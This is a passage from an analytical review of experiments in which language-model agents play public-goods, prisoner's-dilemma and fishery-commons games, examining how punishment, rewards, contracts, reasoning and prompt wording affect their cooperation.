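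Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 reduced the net loss from each token contributed, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.39 to 1.43 tokens. Its agents chose the group with sanctions only 12.4% of the time in that run, so most of them were in a large sanction-free group where they could still earn more by free riding. Because o1-mini's behavior varies so much, a single run is not enough to establish that the higher multiplier caused the drop.

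None of these tests removed the sanctioning group. To measure the effect of punishment, the researchers would need to assign agents to the two groups at random and keep the groups the same size.

### Rewarding more than punishing

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that every model gave more rewards than punishments. o3-mini-high had the highest ratio, at 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 for the students in Erfurt. The ratio doesn't measure how much an agent punished. A model that sends one punishment and twenty rewards has a much lower ratio than one that sends one of each, although both punish the same amount.

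The average payoffs allow a rough estimate of the amount. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so they leave the average unchanged. Each punishment point costs the group 4 tokens. If $c$ is the mean contribution and $p$ is the average number of punishment points each agent sent per round, then

$$\text{mean payoff} = 40 + 0.6c - 4p$$

Solving for $p$ with the published payoffs gives the following estimates.

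| Model | Payoff expected without punishment | Reported payoff | Punishment points per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini-low | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview | 45.5 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.6 | 45.7 | 0.7 |
| o1-mini | 43.2 | 39.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 46.8 | 1.1 |
| o3-mini-medium | 46.6 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.9 | 41.4 | 1.9 |
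| o3-mini-high | 47.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |

These numbers are approximate, partly because the reported per-round and whole-game payoffs don't quite match for some models. They also depend on the program having applied the published payoff rule. Even so, GPT-4o seems to be the only model that hardly punished. Llama apparently punished about as much as o1-mini, but its ratio was far lower because it also spent most of its 20 sanctioning tokens on rewards.

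The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is particularly odd because its agents sent about three punishment points per round in the sanctioning group, even though they never gave fewer than 6 tokens and usually gave at least 15. Much of this punishment must have gone to agents who had contributed generously. It may resemble the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people, but showing this would require knowing how much each punisher had contributed.

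In the Erfurt experiment, each punishment point a student received was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in that student's next contribution, while rewards had no reliable effect. Gürerk separated the two kinds of sanction in a further experiment. A group that could only punish did as well as one that could both punish and reward. In a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels.

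Llama kept contributing nearly everything in a group that relied mainly on rewards, an approach that did not work for people. The rewards may have worked better on Llama, or the threat of punishment may have been enough even though members rarely used it. Llama might also have contributed just as much without sanctions.

Whether rewards can encourage giving depends on how agents distribute them. If contributors send 3 tokens to each of the other contributors and nothing to free riders, a contributor in a group of seven receives 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 it could gain by free riding. If everyone receives the same reward, free riding remains just as profitable. One Llama agent decided to reward everyone equally, but all the agents were contributing fully by then, so this doesn't show how it would have treated a free rider. In the last round, it considered favouring agents who had received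 fewer rewards before, although it could not identify them because the numbers had been reshuffled.

The agents' stated reasons give little sign that fear of punishment drove their contributions. The researchers used GPT-4o to categorise the justifications. In the four conventional models' reasons for contributing, it found a wish to avoid retaliation or punishment in 13.5%, appeals to cooperation in 91.5%, and appeals to maximising payoffs in 84.5%.

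The cooperative models considered their own earnings, but some seem to have misunderstood how to increase them. A Llama agent gave 20 tokens in round six to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, giving 20 tokens instead of 10 directly lowers an agent's payoff by 7.7 tokens. The larger contribution can increase its earnings overall only if it leads to more rewards, less punishment or higher contributions from others. The agent also mentioned influencing rewards and punishments, so its answer combined a sound strategic reason with a mistaken one.

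### Giving and punishing in one-shot games

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested giving and punishing separately and did not let agents choose a group. In their public-goods game, four players each have 100 points and must contribute all or nothing. The pool doubles and is split equally, so each contributed point returns 0.5 points to the player who gave it. The prompt describes a single decision and mentions no sanctions, so a payoff maximiser should keep the points.

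Two other games test whether a model will give up 6 points to remove 30 from another player. In one, according to the prompt, the model gave its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In the other, the model sees one player take points from another. Neither prompt offers a later benefit for punishing. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model contributed or punished.

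| Model | Contributed to the pool | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a player who took from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% |

In these three families, the reasoning model contributed much less often than its counterpart. The drop was small in the fourth family, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99% of trials without extended thinking and 93% with it. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models range from near-total cooperation to near-total defection in Affonso's experiments.

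Models in the same family may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also changed how GPT-4o reached its answer. Its contribution rate was 96% when it answered directly, dropped sharply when it had to write five or six reasoning steps, and was 33% with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut the rate by more than half. That instruction may have suggested that the first answer was wrong, but the reasoning-step result doesn't have this problem.

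Writing out reasons doesn't always stop a model from contributing, however. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, every agent had to write its reasoning before giving a number, and GPT-4o always gave more than 5 tokens. It made nearly all of its decisions in the sanctioning group, which could explain the difference. Its reasons may also have been shorter, and it could choose an amount between everything and nothing.

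Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. The OpenAI and Gemini reasoning models punished less in both games, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished less in one and more in the other. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the pool, but it spent points to punish in most trials of both games, which a payoff maximiser would not have done.

The one-shot results also help explain why models preferred rewards when they could choose between the two sanctions. DeepSeek-V3 sent only one punishment for every twenty rewards in the group-choice game, but it punished 90% of partners who gave nothing in Li and Shirado's one-shot game. It is evidently willing to punish free riders, but in the group-choice game nobody gave 5 tokens or fewer, and it could reward contributors instead. GPT-4o rarely punished a partner for failing to give, even when no reward was available, so its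 reluctance may be more general. It was much more willing to punish a player who took from somebody else, but free riders in a public-goods game fail to give rather than take.

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 in mixed groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. GPT-4o contributed less over time when its group included o1, and the drop was larger with more o1 players. The o1 players contributed more when grouped with GPT-4o. Both models therefore responded to what others did, and GPT-4o's high contributions among copies of itself were at least partly conditional cooperation.

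Across the two studies, DeepSeek-V3's results come closest to suggesting that punishment raises contributions. It contributed in 23% of one-shot games without sanctions, but gave 72% of its endowment in the game where it nearly always chose a group with sanctions. Each token returned less in the second game when all seven agents were in the same group, which should have discouraged giving. But that game also lasted 15 rounds, allowed partial contributions and offered rewards, any of which could have raised the average. Running the 15-round game with only the sanction-free group available would show how much DeepSeek-V3 gives without the sanctions.

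## Recent models when cooperation does or does not pay

Most models in the experiments so far are small or date from early 2025 or before. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a somewhat newer set: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and the older GPT-4o. The models played four games unmodified, then again with added rules that let a selfish player profit from cooperating. None of these rules is costly punishment, but all of them can make free riding less profitable, so the study shows whether models cooperate when it benefits them and stop when it doesn't.

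### Without any support for cooperation

In this version of the public-goods game, each of three players either contributes one token or keeps it. If $k$ players contribute, the payoffs are

$$\pi_{\text{contribute}} = \frac{1.5k}{3}, \qquad \pi_{\text{keep}} = 1 + \frac{1.5k}{3}$$

Each player earns 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. The marginal per-capita return is 0.5, so a player always gains 0.5 by keeping its token. The prompt labels the choices A0 and A1 and instructs the player to maximise its total points and give a probability for each choice. Every model except the non-reasoning Gemini had to reason step by step before answering.

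The other three games, the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, have two players each. In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which the other multiplies and can choose whether to share. In the traveler's dilemma, both players name a price from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2.

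When the models played the games once, with no added rules, they almost never cooperated, except for GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games and about 20% of the time in the public-goods game. Average earnings in the public-goods game were 1.017. Earnings equal 1 plus half the share of tokens contributed, so the models contributed about 3.4% of their tokens on average. GPT-4o's 20% averaged over six models is 3.3%, so the other five contributed practically nothing.

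Earlier studies linked free riding to reasoning models. Here the non-reasoning Gemini, which had to answer without giving an explanation, kept its token as consistently as the others, but keeping the token is also the correct answer to this prompt.

### What the added rules do to a free rider

Tewolde and colleagues call each set of added rules a mechanism. The simplest is repetition. The same players meet again and again, and the prompt puts the chance of another round at 80%. A player who keeps its token while the other two contribute earns 2 instead of 1.5. If the others respond by keeping theirs, the free rider earns 1 instead of 1.5 in each later round. The prompts show only the last three rounds, so suppose the others hold back for three rounds. The expected loss is

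$$0.5 \times (0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3) \approx 0.98$$

which is almost twice the 0.5 that free riding gained.

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round but can see what their new partners did before, so a free rider loses the contributions of strangers. However, a player who withholds its token to punish a known free rider looks like a free rider too. The researchers therefore tested a simple version, which shows the partners' own past rounds, and a fuller version, which also shows the histories of the players those partners had met.

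Mediation lets players delegate their decision to a program whose plan everyone can read. A good plan contributes for all three players if they all delegate, and contributes nothing if anyone stays out. When the other two delegate, a player earns 1.5 by joining them and 1 by staying out and keeping their token.

Contracts transfer points between players based on their choices. For example, a player that keeps its token might have to give up 1 point, split between the other two. If the others contribute, that player then earns 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 1.5 it would get by contributing. The models propose contracts, vote on them, and decide whether to sign the winner, which takes effect only if everyone signs. They vote on proposed mediators in the same way.

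Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism, meaning that no player gains by deviating alone. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too. A selfish player in the repeated game therefore has to judge whether the others will cooperate, so a model that keeps its token in that game has not necessarily miscalculated.

### Cooperation under each mechanism

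The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. They would score 0% if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated. In the public-goods game, this is also the share of tokens contributed. Every possible combination of the six models played three times, so most groups included more than one model.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public-goods game | Public-goods game after selection |
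|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 59% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple version | 32% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | 10% | – |
| Mediation | 70% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The last column is calculated without further play, starting with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increasing the share of models that earn more than average. This imitates users switching to whichever model earns them the most. Without a mechanism, this selection removes the few contributions GPT-4o made. With repetition, it raises contributions from 33% to 99%, although no model changes how it plays.

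The models' earnings help explain that jump. In the repeated game, Claude and both versions of Gemini earn at least 1.49 of the possible 1.5 against the population that remains after selection, so they must contribute almost everything when they meet one another. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen earn between 1.24 and 1.31, and often keep their token in the first round. Much of the low average therefore comes from mixed groups, where a single free rider can stop two other players from cooperating when they would otherwise have continued.

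The study reports earnings for each model, and these are the public-goods results on their own.

| Mean earnings | None | Repetition | Reputation, simple | Reputation, fuller | Mediation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.64 |
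| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.78 |

High earnings don't imply high contributions, because a free rider in a generous group earns the most. Low earnings can be more informative, because a player who always keeps its token earns at least 1 whatever the others do. Both Geminis must therefore have contributed in the fuller reputation game and received too little in return. This fits the first round of the reputation games, when the other four models kept their tokens at least half the time. Qwen earned the most in both versions, so selfish users would have had little reason to prefer the more cooperative Gemini.

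Earnings under contracts include payments between players, so some exceed 1.5. Claude's 0.85 is odd because a player can secure at least 1 by refusing to sign and keeping its token. The standard error is 0.62, so a few contracts with large losses may account for it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. A model that signs an agreement against its own interest is not maximising its points, despite being prompted to do so.

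Mediation worked less well in the public-goods game than in the others. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed plans that did not support cooperation, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator. With three players, one refusal is enough to stop a well-designed mediator from contributing. By contrast, 94% of the contracts proposed for this game made contributing at least as profitable as keeping, whatever the other players did.

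### The reasons the models gave

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to mark which of 15 kinds of reason appeared in the written reasoning of each answer. In the public-goods game, about 90% of answers mentioned maximising the player's own payoff. Without a mechanism, only a few answers, all from the reasoning version of Gemini, mentioned trust or the good of the group. With mechanisms, the answers still mostly cited the player's own payoff and the game's equilibrium, but now as reasons to cooperate.

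These reasons are consistent with strategic contribution, but they also repeat the instruction in the prompt. The models' actions are better evidence. Contributions rose from 3% to 88% when contracts became available, even though the goal stayed the same, so the models were not following a fixed habit of giving or free riding.

The models often cited trust and the chance to influence others under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever elsewhere. This makes sense, since other players' intentions matter much less once a contract is signed. Under reputation, 58% of answers expressed uncertainty about what the others would do. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history yet, so partners gained little from a good record.

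In a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. Cooperation under repetition hardly changed. A selfish player could cooperate at every value tested, because cooperation in that game is already sustainable at 50%, so the result doesn't show whether the models ignored the future. A run at 30% would be more useful, because cooperation should then disappear. Under reputation, cooperation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentives.

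### How far a contract resembles punishment

Contracts and punishment can both make free riding unprofitable. A contract that takes 1 point from a free rider more than cancels its gain of 0.5, and five punishment points remove more than a free rider gains in Teo's game. If a model contributes only when such a contract is in force, its contributions depend on enforcement.

Contracts differ from punishment mainly in that nobody has to decide to enforce them. Once everyone has signed a good contract, the payment is certain. The model needs to read its new payoffs correctly, but not to predict what angry or public-spirited players will do. We therefore can't infer from high contributions under contracts whether the same models would respond to a threat that other players might not carry out.

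Contracts also transfer tokens between players, whereas punishment destroys them. A contract needs everyone's consent in advance, so a free rider can block it by refusing to sign, but cannot opt out of being punished. A contract also sets the payment for each action before play starts, so players cannot use it for the revenge and antisocial punishment that weakened cooperation in cities like Muscat and Athens.

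Repetition is closer to punishment in that the other players must choose to carry out the threat. But they can only do so by keeping their own tokens, which in a group of three also hurts the player who did nothing wrong, whereas costly punishment can single out the free rider.

### Twenty-five models without a stated goal

Affonso tested a wider range of models in 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The example prompt includes the rules, the history, the number of rounds and a request for a choice, but it doesn't specify a goal for the model.

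Cooperation rates vary to some extent by company. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso attributes these patterns to each company's training, but the experiment does not vary training, so it can't show which part of training matters.

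Some comparisons also involve models that faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as scripted opponents, with five trials for each pairing. Nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, with one trial each. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 30 points less than its larger ones, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation rises with capability. But the Haiku models played many opponents that rarely cooperate, and a model that reciprocates would cooperate less against them.

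How much the opponents matter is clear from the models' responses to the previous round.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
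| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 is a strong conditional cooperator by this measure, which may explain why it still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, when retaliation is no longer possible. Affonso takes this as a sign that the model may value cooperation for its own sake. But the same figure would result if Opus followed the rates in the table in every round, including the last, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. That is plausible, since several of the scripts defect often. The fall from nearly 100% in round one would then come from meeting defectors, with no last-round effect. Cooperating in the last round still isn't strategic, but on this reading it looks much more like reciprocity than unconditional giving.

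Gemini 3 Pro completely stopped cooperating in round ten, which conditional cooperation can't explain. Affonso's abstract describes this as defecting "when punishment becomes impossible", but the only punishment in these games is the opponent's refusal to cooperate later. No player can give up points to reduce another's. Even so, among the newer models, this is the clearest case of cooperation that depends on a threat.

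The ten cooperation games include three public-goods games for four players, with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Affonso's main results pool them with prisoner's dilemmas and other games, so the pooled rates can't show whether the models give more when the return is higher. The rules as written multiply the pool by the return and then share it equally, so a return of 0.8 would give each player back only 0.2 tokens per token contributed, and contributing would leave the whole group poorer. This is probably a mistake in the description, but if the prompts had the same wording, contributing nothing would have been best for everyone.

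In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less often after its opponent cooperated (14.3% of rounds) than after its opponent defected (22.2%). The same model contributed nearly everything in the group-choice experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, almost always in the group with sanctions. The wording could matter as much as the sanctions, because that experiment asked for contributions to a shared project, while many of Affonso's games ask for a choice between two meaningless letters.

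### Maximising a score when others can punish

Two experiments from 2025 include both real punishment and an instruction to earn as much as possible. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a ten-round public-goods game together, with punishment at the 1-to-3 rate. The researchers vary the multiplier and whether players can send a one-word message.

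| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but lowered earnings by 57 tokens per player. Contributions add to the group's earnings, so the additional punishment must have cost each player more than 57 tokens. The paper explains that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets of exploitation and punishment.

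With a multiplier of 4.0 and four players, each token contributed returns exactly 1 token to its contributor. Players lose nothing by contributing, so the high-stakes version is not really a dilemma. Yet without messages, contributions were only 7 percentage points higher than with a multiplier of 1.6, where a player loses 0.6 tokens for every token contributed. Agents that calculated carefully should have noticed that at 4.0 they could avoid punishment without losing any tokens.

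The paper describes the 100% result as the best possible outcome for the group, but the earnings seem too low for that. To earn 184.4 tokens at the lower multiplier with a contribution rate of 48%, each player needed a total endowment of at least 143 tokens over the game. With the same endowment at the higher multiplier, full contribution would have earned each player at least 573 tokens, but they earned 480. Perhaps players punished one another despite contributing, or perhaps the rate is the share of players who gave something rather than the share of tokens given.

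Another part of the study shows that text can outweigh the threat of punishment. Some agents first played a series of shorter games, several without punishment, and read lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 had written about each. They then earned 27.4% less in the main game than agents that had played no earlier games. One DeepSeek agent defected from the first round because the lessons had taught it that mutual defection would dominate. The researchers found this kind of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they coded, and in under 5% when neutral advice replaced the lessons. The agents had applied conclusions from one game to another with different payoffs.

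The other experiment, *PGG-Bench* by the developer lechmazur, put 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 into groups of five. Players start with 20 tokens and carry their balance through ten rounds. Each round they exchange public messages, contribute any part of their balance to a pool that is multiplied by 1.6, and can then spend up to 10 tokens to punish one other player at the 1-to-3 rate. Their instructions are to maximise their tokens relative to the other players.

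That last phrase changes the players' incentives. A contributed token returns 0.32 tokens to every player, including the contributor. The contributor loses 0.68 tokens while each of the others gains 0.32, so the contributor falls one token behind every other player. This would be true even if the return were above 1. Contributing can improve a player's relative position only by changing what the others do later, for instance by making them punish that player less.

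Relative scoring gives even a perfectly rational player a motive to punish that is unrelated to free riding, because spending 1 token on punishment brings the player 2 tokens closer to a rival who is ahead. The published messages include many calls to attack the leader, such as DeepSeek R1's "Punish the highest to prevent dominance". Claude 3.5 Sonnet told another player that it had punished them for contributing too much. The developer chose these examples, so they don't show how common such punishment was.

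Spending on punishment varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent about 20% of its tokens on it and ranked last, while several models spent about 1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed the most and had the highest average balance, 237 tokens, but ranked only thirteenth because its contributions also raised its rivals' balances. The winner, o1, averaged 154 tokens. DeepSeek R1 contributed the least and ranked twelfth.

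With messages, contributions rose during the middle rounds and dropped at the end. In a version without messages, contributions started at 37% of players' balances and fell to 25% by round nine, and the rate of punishment more than doubled. Players started with 20 tokens, but median final balances were between 4 and 12. Since the pool can only add tokens to the group, punishment must have destroyed more than the pool created, unless a few players finished with very large balances.

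Both experiments keep the punishment stage in every version, so neither can show whether the threat of punishment raised contributions. The cooperation games in Affonso's study and in the study by Tewolde and colleagues never include costly punishment. So none of the four studies compares matched arms with and without punishment, and only Affonso's includes models released in 2026.

### What the instruction explains

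GPT-4o contributed about 20% of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot game, compared with 96% in Li and Shirado's, although the return on a token was 0.5 in both. Tewolde and colleagues' instruction to maximise points may explain part of the gap. But they also required GPT-4o to reason step by step, which had lowered its contributions in Li and Shirado's experiment too, and the two prompts described the choice differently. The sentence about credits that Liu and colleagues added to their profiles is a cleaner test of how much a stated goal matters.

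Models instructed to pursue a selfish goal can still cooperate when the incentives favor it. Tewolde and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same selfish goal in every game. It almost always defected in the single-round prisoner's dilemma, but earned an average of 1.81 in the repeated version, where mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1. Models with this goal are not all equally strategic. GPT-5.2, with the same goal, often kept its token at the start of the repeated public-goods game, where Claude and Gemini did better by cooperating with each other.

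A model's cooperation under a contract and its free riding without one both follow from the goal in the prompt, so the cooperation is no better evidence of the model's character than the free riding. Affonso planned to vary the goal but did not run those versions at scale.

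## Harvesting a shared resource with and without punishment

In two simulations, language model agents share a lake whose fish can run out. In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), the agents can talk but cannot fine one another, whereas people in the 1992 commons experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner could. In a 2025 simulation, the agents can also punish one another. GovSim shows how much restraint models exercise without enforcement, and the later simulation could in principle show how much restraint punishment adds.

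### One month on the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running the same model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once. If they ask for more fish than are in the lake, the program hands the fish out at random. A scripted mayor then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Fishing ends for good if the stock falls below 5 tons; otherwise, the run lasts twelve months.

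Suppose the lake is full. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can catch the same amount next month. If each catches 12, only 40 remain and the lake recovers to 80, which lowers the sustainable catch to 8 tons each. If each catches 20, the lake is empty. Over the year, an agent earns 120 tons if everyone catches 10 tons a month, but only 20 if the group empties the lake in the first month.

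When fewer than 50 tons remain after the harvest, each ton left in the water returns 0.4 tons to every agent, the same as a token in Teo's public-goods game. But the 0.4 figure assumes that all five agents share the loss from overfishing. If one agent catches 11 tons while the other four keep catching 10, the lake recovers only to 98, and that agent has to cut its next catch to 8 to refill it, so it gains 1 ton and loses 2. An agent gains from taking slightly too much only if the others cut back to make up for it, or if the game ends before the agent has to reduce its own catch.

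Each agent's instructions are to optimise its income over many months, but they don't specify how many. A selfish agent that expects the others to hold back therefore has a good reason to hold back too, even though nobody can punish it. This makes GovSim a weak test of unselfishness and a better test of whether a model can work out how much it gains from its own restraint.

### Survival without enforcement

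Piatti and colleagues wrote three versions of the game that share the same arithmetic. One is about fish, one about sheep on a shared pasture, and one about factories polluting a river. Each model played each version five times. The table lists the models that lasted all twelve months in at least one run.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
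| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |

Most of the other models used up the resource in the first month. All of these models are now old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the differences between the columns still matter. GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake but never the pasture, although fish and grass regrow in the same way. A fixed tendency toward restraint or greed should have produced similar results in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agent has to track only one quantity, while the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

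GPT-4o also made the opposite mistake and fished too little. The fish population survived in every run, but each agent caught only about 71 tons over the year, or 6 a month, when it could have caught 10.

### Telling the agents where the limit is

In moral philosophy, universalization means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Piatti and colleagues tried to prompt this reasoning by adding a sentence to each agent's memory, which was that if everyone catches more than a certain amount, the lake will shrink next month. The program fills in the correct amount, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. On average, groups with the sentence survived four months longer, and each agent caught 29 tons more.

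The sentence contains both a moral consideration and the answer to a calculation, so an improvement could come from either. GPT-4o's result in the fishery suggests that the calculation was responsible, because its catch rose from 71 tons to 117, close to the maximum. An overcautious fisher would catch more after learning the true limit, but not out of concern for others.

Piatti and colleagues also tested the relevant skills outside the game, with 150 problems for each skill. Some of their fishery results follow, along with how long the same models kept the fish from running out.

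| Model | Predicted next month's stock correctly | Calculated the sustainable catch | Chose a sustainable catch | Months survived | Months survived when told the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 61% | 6% | 5% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 1% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 76% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 78% | 66% | 45% | 6.6 | 12.0 |
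| GPT-4o | 74% | 100% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral could rarely calculate the limit, and they emptied the lake in the first month. When the prompt stated the limit, with no punishment for ignoring it, they survived every run. This is consistent with the explanation that they overfished because they could not foresee the effect on the stock.

Llama-3-70B, by contrast, usually found the limit when asked for it, but almost never chose a catch below it. It apparently didn't use its ability to calculate a sustainable catch when deciding how much to fish. When the prompt included the limit, it too survived every run.

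A selfish agent with excellent foresight might also empty the lake if it expected the other four to do so, because there would be nothing left to save. Telling such an agent the limit should change little, since the others could still overfish. The large improvements make this explanation less likely, although an agent might take the sentence as a hint about what the others will do.

In the pasture version, Llama-3-70B overgrazed in the first month of every run even though it was given the limit, which it had found unaided in 65% of the test problems. Missing information therefore does not fully explain the overuse.

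Across all the models, skill at choosing a sustainable catch accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time, and the other skills each accounted for between 69% and 82%. The test of choosing a sustainable catch is almost the same problem as the game's first month, so the 92% is less impressive than it looks. The other correlations could reflect general ability, since models good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others. Piatti and colleagues describe one of the tests as measuring beliefs about other agents, but the model only has to state the most that each fisherman can catch without shrinking the stock, which it can do without predicting what anybody will do.

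### Newer models on the same lake

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted the full year, and the smaller retested models again failed within two months. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 did best. It survived every run, and each agent caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons.

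GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Its five agents caught 20 tons each, exactly one fifth of the lake. This looks more like fair division than greed, because an agent trying to get ahead would have asked for more than its fifth. When Curvo and colleagues added the sentence about the limit, the same model caught the maximum sustainable amount all year.

Yet GPT-4o-mini contributed generously in the group-choice experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. A general tendency to cooperate can't easily explain both results. The model can contribute to a pool without forecasting anything, because the prompt includes the rule that tokens in the pool multiply, but to preserve a lake it has to work out what will be left next month.

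In public-goods games without sanctions, reasoning models have often contributed less than conventional ones. In GovSim, however, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models with reasoning-oriented training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Both results make sense if reasoning helps a model pursue its own payoff, because a model gains by keeping its tokens in a one-shot public-goods game but by leaving fish in the lake when income over many months counts. The paper also found that older models benefited most from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better with vaguer guidance.

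How well models manage a resource also depends on how the task is described. Curvo and colleagues reversed the game so that agents shared a house and had to remove trash before it piled up. Most of the models that failed in the fishery succeeded here, including GPT-4o-mini. Curvo and colleagues relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to name large numbers in both games, so they catch too many fish but remove plenty of trash.

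### Whether talk works as punishment

Piatti and colleagues removed the group chat for the four models that had survived more than 10% of their runs. Without it, the share of catches above the sustainable limit rose from about 24% to 45%, averaged over the four models and three scenarios. They report this as a 22% increase and cite it as evidence that communication is critical to cooperation.

The effect on survival was much weaker. Groups without the chat lasted about one month less on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the twelve combinations of model and scenario, groups lasted longer without the chat in five, longer with it in five, and equally long in two. A group can survive many catches above the limit if each exceeds it only slightly and other agents catch less.

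If talk does help, it may work as an informal sanction, with agents harvesting less to avoid criticism. GPT-4-turbo classified most of the messages as negotiation or information sharing, and only about 1% as excuses or punishments. The 1% figure probably understates criticism, because a polite complaint about someone's catch could easily count as persuasion or disagreement, which are both types of negotiation. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4-turbo's labels 72% of the time.

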